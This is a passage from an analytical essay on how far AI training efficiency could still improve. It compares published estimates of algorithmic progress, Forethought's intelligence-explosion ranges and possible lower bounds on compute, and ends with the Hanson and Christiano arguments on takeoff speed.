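By the same equation, a six-OOM improvement in efficiency adds 0.168 × ln(10⁶), or 2.3 points on the scale, which is a little more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the straight line holds that far, closing a gap of six OOMs would let developers match today's best model with a millionth of the compute, or build one about 2.3 points better with the same compute.

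The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, he listed each model that had reached that level with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line to the falling compute requirement. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average weighted by how much he trusted each line.

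Much of the difference between these two figures comes from a single trend line, the one for a score of 45, where the compute requirement seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, but nobody had improved methods tenfold in that week. Without this line, Scher's weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. Ho gives a more extreme example from the same kind of data. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar ability and about a fifth of the training compute, and the same improvement every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

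In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and a very large model from Meta. Scher removed both and still found a median fall of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought these figures were too high, because later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks and often reason at length before answering, which shifts compute from training to running. The critic nonetheless forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year on Scher's measure. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

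Scher notes that he measured only catch-up progress. Unlike the first company to reach an ability, a company trying to match it already knows that the ability is possible and can often learn from the first company's methods or outputs.

The official *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate, with the compute needed for a given ability falling by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. After reviewing them all, Ho gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

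### Gains that grow with scale

The rate in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, about a threefold gain every year, implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly ten years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced that gain. In their experiments, mentioned earlier, most innovations helped only a little, but two helped much more on large machines.

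They began by undoing the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For instance, they changed how the network keeps its numbers in a stable range, or how it tracks word order. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. If the gains had multiplied together, a modern model would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network. When the researchers made all the changes at once, it was only 7.9 times as efficient, because some of the improvements did the same job as others.

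They then added estimates from other papers for better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and measured how quickly each kind improved with compute, C. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. The compute a transformer needs to match the loss of an LSTM that uses compute C therefore grows only as C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

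This fits their direct measurements. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss that takes about a hundred times more compute to reach. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they give for a notable 2023 model, yields a 352-fold advantage.

The second innovation whose benefit grows with scale is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, OpenAI advised making models much larger while adding relatively little text. Two years later, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that the two should grow at the same rate. By 2023, following DeepMind's advice reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.7.

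| Source of the gain, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| All other innovations in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.5 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. An earlier version of the work put their share at 91%, at a larger scale. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total, and the researchers suggest that better data or many small innovations could explain the rest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. If computer chips kept to Moore's law, they improved more than that, by about 32-fold in ten years.

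The extrapolation is bold, because the 2023 figure lies about five OOMs beyond the largest LSTM the researchers trained, and their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, without changing the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that people have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at large scale, and a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs. All of the totals are less reliable than the finding that large machines benefit more.

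### Why one number cannot describe the gain

If an innovation's benefit depends on scale, any figure for how much more efficient language models have become needs to specify the scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the gains at different scales using an earlier version of the same experiments. At the scales actually used for training runs, which grew over time, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. The difference may be even greater, because these figures treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Other researchers have estimated its benefit at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, or 20-fold at 10²⁰, and found that it grows with scale.

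The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last, without ever changing the design. Its models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the annual rate of progress is zero.

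The efficiency gap of a first superhuman system would depend on scale in the same way. Suppose some future method improves on that system's method as the transformer improved on the LSTM, with the same two exponents. The gap would then be about 1.6 OOMs wider for a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the 100-day run on Colossus) than for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but if it does, experiments on small machines would greatly understate how much compute it saves on a very large machine.

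Some innovations are less useful at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper which claims that carefully filtering the training text helps small models but harms very large ones, so with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Better data and copying from larger models

Ho finds a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to reconcile with what he knows of the models' designs. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3, so at that rate V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs differ in several ways, but none of the differences obviously explains a gain that large.

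Better training text may explain part of the fall in compute. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it explains most of the measured gains, especially from 2022 to 2024, when he thinks developers were mostly scaling up models and data. Companies moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and chose text that suited the tasks they wanted their models to do.

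In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newest text instead of the 2019 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while using the newest recipe instead of the 2019 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

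When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give. They offer several reasons why this is so far below the threefold rate of 2024. Their models were too small to benefit from innovations that help mainly at scale, and they didn't count new sources of text or text written by models. They also think better recipes have mattered most by making very large training runs possible, which doesn't show up as a saving in compute.

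Better data counts toward the efficiency gap if developers could have had it when they built the first system, because training on badly chosen text is wasteful even with a perfect network. But the supply of better data is limited. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same copy of the web, and choosing better among the same pages can improve results only up to a point.

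Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, is harder to classify. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Comparing the two models alone gives a saving of more than thirtyfold, but training DistilBERT required training BERT first, so the whole process took 103% of BERT's training compute.

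For this reason, Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate in 2025. Scher objects that there is no principled reason to exclude them, since developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. Each choice suits a different question. An estimate of how soon a small company could copy a superhuman system should count distillation. Anyone judging whether the first such system was inefficient should be much more careful about counting it, because that system's developers had no superhuman teacher to imitate. Distillation lets a student match its teacher with little compute, but it does little to raise the best ability anyone can reach, because a company already at the frontier has no better teacher.

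Distillation produces a model that needs less compute to run, however much compute went into training it. So if a developer distils the first superhuman system into one that runs on a thousandth of the compute, the gap in *running* compute was at least 3 OOMs. That saving would show very little about the gap in training compute.

### How long six orders of magnitude would take

The rates are easier to compare by asking how long each would take to produce an efficiency gain of six OOMs. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time in years is

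6 / log₁₀(r).

At 3 times a year it takes 12.6 years, at 6 times a year 7.7 years, and at 60 times a year 3.4 years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Years for six OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 31 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 19 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 12.6 |
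| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 7.7 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 6 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 3.4 |

The lower rates come mostly from work that isolates particular innovations, and the higher ones from comparisons of finished models, which include gains from better data, distillation and training aimed at the tests. The higher rates also cover only a couple of years. Reaching six orders of magnitude at 60 times a year would take more than three years, but Scher measured that pace over two and a half years at most, and over only a few months for some levels of ability. As Tadepalli points out, researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated pages from the training text.

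### When an expensive system came first

The claim about superhuman systems concerns a sequence in which an expensive system reaches an ability first and cheaper ones follow. Something similar has already happened on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test made up of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did very badly on them for years.

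In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of about 88% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The score exceeded the 85% mark for the organization's main prize, but it cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize verified 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. The price of roughly the same score had fallen almost 390-fold, or 2.6 OOMs.

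The o3 preview was so expensive because it answered each puzzle 1,024 times. With only six answers per puzzle, it scored 76%. Gaining the last 12 points took about 170 times as much compute, and a later model that was only somewhat better at each attempt could avoid most of that extra compute. Similarly, a great deal of extra searching added little strength to chess programs that were already strong. If the first superhuman system passes the human level by making an enormous number of attempts, a modest improvement in its method could also save several OOMs of compute.

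The ARC figures, however, are in dollars rather than compute. The price of a task is the number of tokens the model produces, times the compute per token, times what the company charges per unit of compute. Only the first two depend on the algorithm. The third includes the company's profit and the cost of chips and electricity, so it can fall without any progress in software. Developers had also known about this kind of puzzle since 2019 and could train their models on similar ones, so part of the saving may not carry over to other reasoning tasks.

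Prices for general use have fallen quickly too. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) quotes a fall of more than 280-fold in two years, or about 17-fold a year, in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but warns against comparing this with measurements of algorithmic efficiency. Scher found a median fall of 37-fold a year in the price per token at a given level of ability, but that leaves out how many tokens a model uses, and models that reason use many more. He therefore prefers another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which measured the cost of completing whole benchmarks and found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and host, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the improvement in chips, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

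*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with the threefold rate from the 2024 study and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The price study is about running models and the 2024 study is about training them, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how far training compute and running cost can diverge. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute. When it reasons before answering, it beats the older model on most benchmarks. But it costs more to run for the same work, because its price per token is about the same and it generates far more tokens. An observer would conclude that the older model's training was inefficient by at least 1 OOM, but couldn't conclude the same about running it.

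Ho's own example avoids the problem of prices by comparing two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, from 2020. Matching the newer model's score with the older methods would have taken far more compute, and Ho calculates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

### What past gains can't show

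Suppose a model needed 10²⁴ FLOP when it first appeared, and developers can match it three years later with 10²² FLOP. The original model was then at least 2 OOMs from the best achievable, because people have actually achieved the lower figure. In general, if developers have already reduced the requirement by a OOMs, the old and the present efficiency gaps are related by

G_old = a + G_now.

The measurements in this section are all estimates of a. Because G_now can't be negative, they put a lower limit on G_old, but they place no further limit on G_now. If a is 2, the old model's gap might have been 2 OOMs, leaving nothing to gain, or 10 OOMs, leaving 8.

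Developers have repeatedly found ways to match a leading model with much less compute within a year or two, so it would be surprising if the first superhuman system were the exception. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some gap, probably 1 OOM or more. It is weaker support for a gap of six OOMs, because that requires the trend to continue for many years after the system appears, and a trend can stay steady until shortly before it reaches a limit. The company in the thought experiment by Gundlach and colleagues could keep reporting gains of 63% a year over the LSTM while making no progress over its own current models.

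The gains of the past decade also don't count toward a future system's gap, because its developers will already be using the transformer, the better balance of model size and data, and whatever else people discover before they build it. If methods improve by another 3 OOMs before the first superhuman system arrives, that system will benefit from all 3, and its gap will consist only of improvements nobody has found by then.

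## How many orders of magnitude could remain?

Past gains don't show how much improvement is left, so estimating the remaining gap requires reasoning about the limit itself. The most explicit attempt is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, which estimates that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its effective limit when AI first takes over AI research completely. They use this estimate to model how fast AI would improve after that point, and they call it "a massive remaining uncertainty".

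### From the first automated researcher to the brain

In their scenario, an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. Because each system is about as capable as a human, it is fair to compare it with the brain.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training this system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 190 days on Colossus at full speed. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, as calculated earlier, so the system's training is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's. Because they are unsure about both training figures, they widen the 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6. They also assume that the finished system does as much useful work per unit of compute as a human expert.

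That range is arguably too narrow. By Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime of learning takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives 2 to 6 OOMs if the system's training takes exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. If the training run could as easily take 10²⁷ or 10²⁹ FLOP, the range widens to 1 to 7 OOMs.

### From the brain to the limit

Human learning isn't perfectly efficient either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess how much each could add.

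| Improvement on human learning | Their reason | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the network's size | People don't live long enough to train so large a brain fully | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | An expert spends at most eight hours a day learning relevant things | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | AI could prepare excellent lessons and superhuman demonstrations | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
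| No biological constraints | Brain signals are slow, and a synapse learns only from its neighbours | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best of human variation | Nobody has all the gene variants that raise intelligence | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly and has to fit its rules into a small genome | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | Copies could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
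| All seven multiplied | | 7,000 to 9 × 10¹³ | 4 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they thought they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the system and human learning gives their total of 6 to 16.

They first added up the high ends as 12 OOMs and lowered that to 10. Lukas Finnveden, a reader, redid the sum and got 14. Davidson agreed and corrected the sum, but left the 10 in place for the time being. The same two reasons now have to account for a reduction of 4 OOMs instead of 2, so the top of the range is a judgement about what sounds reasonable and doesn't follow from the list.

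An earlier note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gave a slightly higher estimate of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. It started from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 5 OOMs more than a human lifetime, and added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on human learning. The midpoint of the August estimate is 11. Half of the difference comes from the smaller training run and half from lowering the top of the range. The 4 to 12 came from Davidson's own forthcoming work, so the two estimates are nearly the same calculation and neither is evidence for the other.

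Both estimates start when the advanced system arrives. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their model that starts several years earlier, with less advanced AI. For that version they added 3 OOMs, giving a range of 9 to 19, because they expect people and weaker AI systems to make those gains before the advanced system arrives.

### How well the ranges hold up

Multiplying all the low guesses together gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14, but totals near either extreme are very unlikely because they require all seven factors to be near the same end of their ranges. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total averages about 9 OOMs and has a 90% chance of lying between 6.6 and 11.2. Lowering the top of the range to 10 and leaving the bottom at 4 puts the middle at 7, which is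 2 OOMs below what the seven guesses imply.

Overlap between the factors could justify a lower figure. The "no biological constraints" factor includes the freedom to use learning rules that adjust a whole network at once, and "better learning rules" may include some of the same gain. Better data and more relevant data also overlap, because perfect training data would contain nothing irrelevant. Coordination is an odd factor to include, because it improves what a team of finished systems can do, while the 10²⁸ FLOP is the compute needed to train one system.

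The largest factor is training on more data relative to the network's size. The estimate for it depends on applying DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, to the brain. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and count one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ in total. Under the rule, a network with that many parameters should be trained on 2 × 10¹⁵, two million times as many. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a network with the right balance of size and data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

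The calculation is bold, given how small that network would be. The earlier formula for training compute gives a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the brain. Reducing this by 4.5 OOMs leaves 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train about 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens. If the rule held for brains, a network 250,000 times smaller than the brain would be as capable as an adult after eight lifetimes of experience.

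No language model of that size comes close. The calculation could still be right, because it is about a network that learns as well as the brain does, and Davidson and Houlden think current methods learn much less efficiently. But like Shulman's argument about how little data children need, it relies on a rule that may not apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance for a brain might be completely different. If evolution has already matched the brain's size to the length of a human life, the gain from this factor could be close to zero, but the lowest value they give is tenfold.

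Other readers thought the ranges were too narrow. One asked why better learning rules should give a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, when the known limits of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that this factor stood for all the improvements nobody had listed, and that it was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people to guess the size of the gains and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range, and thought a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

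Finnveden didn't find 14 OOMs so extreme, since the estimate is about what arbitrarily powerful technology could do. He noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would come on top of human learning. Davidson then tried raising the upper end of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 OOMs, which would make the total 6 to 22 OOMs. This seemed too high to him, but he called it a reasonable choice.

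Davidson maintained that his list was still evidence, because he could have found no large improvements on the brain in his interviews, but he found several. That seems right. The list gives specific reasons to think that human learning is well short of the limit, but almost no reason to prefer an estimate of 10 OOMs to one of 5 or 20.

### Upward and downward gains

Davidson and Houlden's 16 OOMs are upward gains, meaning how much more capable a system could become with the same 10²⁸ FLOP of training. They measure this by the compute that the old methods would need to match it. The efficiency gap is a downward measure of how much less compute could produce the same capability, so 6 to 16 OOMs is not an estimate of it.

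The table shows what happens if someone confuses the two.

| OOMs | Upward: equivalent compute with the old methods | Downward: compute to train the same system | Time for the downward case on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10³² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 years |
| 6 | 10³⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 58 days |
| 11 | 10³⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 50 seconds |
| 16 | 10⁴⁴ FLOP | 10¹² FLOP | Half a millisecond |

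A downward gain of 6 OOMs would be remarkable but not absurd, since it means training an expert researcher with a hundredth of the compute of a human lifetime. A downward gain of 16 OOMs means training one with 10¹² FLOP, which a single chip can perform in half a millisecond. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough compute to train a network of about 90,000 parameters on 1.8 million tokens, or perhaps a dozen novels.

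The two kinds of gain can differ because better methods often help more at larger scales. Suppose the best algorithm needs k × Cˢ FLOP to do what the first system's method does with C, where k and s are constants. If s is 1, the best algorithm saves the same factor at every scale, and the upward and downward gains are equal. If s is less than 1, its advantage grows with compute. Starting from C₀, the downward gain in OOMs is

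d = log₁₀ C₀ − log₁₀(k × C₀ˢ).

The upward gain u is how many OOMs of extra compute the old method would need to match the best algorithm running on C₀. It satisfies k × (C₀ × 10ᵘ)ˢ = C₀, and solving for u gives

d = s × u.

For the move from LSTMs to transformers, s was about 0.72. With that value, an upward gain of 16 OOMs corresponds to a downward gain of 11.5, which would let a single H100 train the system in about 15 seconds. If s were 0.25, the downward gain would be only 4 OOMs, and training would take 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as a human lifetime. So the brain could be using close to the least compute that human-level ability requires, even if the top of Forethought's range is right. Nobody knows what s would be for algorithms that don't exist yet, or whether one value would hold over so many OOMs.

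Davidson and Houlden's estimate also adds a downward gain to upward gains. The 2 to 6 OOMs between the system and human learning are a downward gain because they compare training compute at roughly equal ability, while the gains above the brain are upward. Their reasoning therefore supports a training efficiency gap of at least 2 to 6 OOMs, plus an unknown part of the other 4 to 10.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the historical evidence. Davidson and Houlden give as one reason for scepticism that nobody has seen gains anywhere near this large. The best example they cite is a 2-OOM improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2. Finnveden pointed out that this was a downward gain, where he would expect less room, and Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument for a low ceiling.

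Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, described earlier, comes closer to measuring an upward gain, because the two models had about the same training compute. A 2- to 5-fold improvement each year compounds to 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over the five years between them. An upward gain of 16 OOMs would be at least four times as large in OOMs.

An upward gain is less dramatic when measured in ability than in OOMs. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 benchmark scale, 16 OOMs would add 6.2 points, or about six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Forethought cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a company could use an upward gain of 6 OOMs to run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The gap between one of these copies and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one.

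### What could put a floor under the compute?

A lower limit has to hold for every possible algorithm, so showing that one method is slow doesn't establish one. The clearest candidates are the need to store knowledge, the need to read inputs, and problems that no known method can solve quickly.

A parameter stored as an 8-bit number can hold at most 8 bits of information. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes allows up to 100 GB for what an adult brain stores. Holding that much would take at least 100 billion 8-bit parameters, or 400 billion if training leaves only 2 useful bits in each. An ordinary neural network that uses all its parameters at every step, at 2 FLOP per parameter, would then need 200 to 800 billion FLOP per step.

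But this is a minimum for memory, and it limits compute only if the system has to use everything it knows all the time. A program can keep most facts on a disk and look up the few it needs. Storage does set a small minimum for training compute, because training has to set every bit at least once. A memory of 100 GB contains 8 × 10¹¹ bits, so the 10¹² FLOP left after a downward gain of 16 OOMs would allow about one operation per bit. This is another reason to doubt a gain that large, at least for a system that has to know as much as Byrnes allows. A gain of 6 OOMs would leave ten billion times as much compute, so this limit wouldn't matter.

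Reading inputs sets a similarly low floor. A system that learns from text has to process each word at least once, and 10¹² FLOP allows more than 6,000 operations for each of the 150 million words that a child hears in twenty years. Images require more computation. A greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels contains 76,800 numbers, so at ten images a second and one operation per pixel, 10¹² operations would cover only about 15 days of video. A system that must learn from years of video needs more than 10¹² operations, unless it can ignore most of the pixels.

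Hard search problems look like a more serious obstacle. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a program has to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and thirty allow 4 × 10³⁰. Even the best known exact methods take exponentially more steps in the worst case as the number of cities grows. If each extra city doubles the work, a program that becomes 16 OOMs more efficient can handle only 53 more cities.

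The writer Ramez Naam has used this kind of growth to argue that AI won't improve explosively. He points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating chemistry is still hard. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theory restricts AI much less. Its best-known results are about finding exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need exact answers in the worst case. Programmers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps are easier than the worst case. By 2007, they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

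Programmers can also make a problem easier by changing it. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as one program taking a thousand times as many steps as another on problems of every size. Those factors are a large part of the efficiency gap, so two programs can face the same theoretical limits and still differ in efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

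Gwern's argument shows that complexity theory doesn't set a general lower bound on the compute needed, but it doesn't show that the true minimum is low. He also notes that gaining the last fraction of a percent of optimality can take enormous amounts of computation. If superhuman research sometimes requires nearly exact solutions to hard problems, even the best algorithm will need a lot of compute for them. Human-level performance doesn't require such solutions, because people reach it with rough methods and can't solve large problems of this kind exactly.

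### Could a home computer from the 1990s be enough?

Yudkowsky has suggested that AGI needs far less compute than any estimate based on the brain. According to *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, he estimated that AGI could run on a home computer from 1995. Commenters on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argued over his remark about a 286, an Intel processor from the early 1980s. One commenter tentatively dated the remark to 2021, and Yudkowsky had qualified it with "or maybe not, I don't know". Both accounts are second-hand, so neither can safely be treated as a considered forecast. Nate Soares takes a milder position in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he writes that he doesn't expect human-level intelligence to need as much compute as a human brain.

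These suggestions imply very large gaps. A fast 286 can do about a million multiplications a second, 9 OOMs fewer than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If a 286 could do the work of the imagined data-centre system, that system's gap in running compute would be almost 15 OOMs. If the 486 home computer in the chess comparison could do it, the gap would be about 13 OOMs.

One of the readers tested the 286 on a much easier task, catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. They assumed that the computer needs three grey pictures of 320 by 240 pixels to work out the ball's path. The processor runs at 12.5 MHz, or 80 nanoseconds per clock cycle, and it takes four cycles to move two bytes into memory. The reader calculated 25 milliseconds to load all three pictures. (Four cycles take 320 nanoseconds, not the 220 in the comment, so the correct figure is 37.)

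They assumed the program would find the ball with a simple filter that does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. At 13 cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, that is 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds, per pixel. Each picture takes 1.1 seconds to process and all three take 3.3 seconds, by which time the ball has landed. The reader thought this underestimated the 286's processing time, since a real program would need more work per pixel.

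An engineer who had written this kind of software replied that the calculation didn't give a good lower bound. A program could start by looking at only one pixel in sixteen, which would cut the filtering to about 0.07 seconds per picture, or 0.2 seconds for all three. Once the program has found the ball, it can search just the small area around it in later pictures. The engineer had once used this trick to speed up a program from 8 pictures a second using the whole processor to 30 a second using 5% of it, a 75-fold gain.

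Loading the pictures takes only about 1% of the 3.3 seconds. The rest is the time taken by one particular method, so the calculation shows only that the 286 is too slow for that method, and the conclusion does not hold for a slightly better one. Estimates of how much computation a task needs often have this weakness, including many estimates for intelligence.

Catching a ball is very different from doing research, though, and the 286's memory is a bigger problem. In its simplest mode it can address one megabyte, which is about the length of one long book and a hundred-thousandth of the 100 GB that Byrnes allows for an adult. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* describes a small language model that runs on an ordinary PC and seems at least as smart as a ten-year-old in most conversations. That model has a billion parameters and needs about 4 GB of memory. Even with enough memory, a 286 would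 take nearly half an hour to produce each token. The 286 could look up facts on a disk, but a skill such as understanding language requires a lot of knowledge at once, and nobody has shown how to fit such a skill into a megabyte.

Cannell thinks that old hardware has no such hidden potential. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that programmers got everything they could out of the Atari long ago, and that no engineer, however clever, is likely to run Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for drawing realistic game worlds, even on a GeForce 2, a graphics card from 2000. But Unreal Engine 5 needs a minimum amount of computation, because it has to calculate every pixel of a detailed picture many times a second. Chess had no such minimum, and the 486 apparently did have hidden potential for playing it.

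General intelligence could turn out to be like either case. According to *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, almost certainly can't run a dangerous AI, and the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly can. Nobody knows where between them the line falls. The more certain of these judgements, about the Commodore 64, again depends on storage rather than speed, because the machine has only 64 kilobytes of memory.

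## Would competition already have removed the inefficiency?

If better software could cut compute use by several orders of magnitude, the companies that pay for the compute would have a strong reason to find it. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a method that does the same work with 10% less compute is worth $1 billion a year, enough to pay a thousand researchers $1 million each. Its rivals are looking for the same savings. On this view, competition will have used up the easy gains by the time anyone can build a superhuman system, so that system will be hard to improve.

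Robin Hanson argued along these lines in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected powerful AI to come from many modest improvements, spread across firms that copy and trade with one another, so that no single insight would put one group far ahead. But many modest improvements can together produce a large efficiency gap. Forty improvements of 40% each multiply to a factor of about 700,000, or 5.8 OOMs. If Hanson is right, people will close the gap slowly, but it could still be large when the first superhuman system appears.

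### Christiano's version of the objection

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay passage by passage, including one about investment. In that passage, Christiano argues that if someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform it. The earlier investors would have collected six months of enormous profits, so he doesn't expect a hugely valuable opportunity to lie unused until one group stumbles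 on it.

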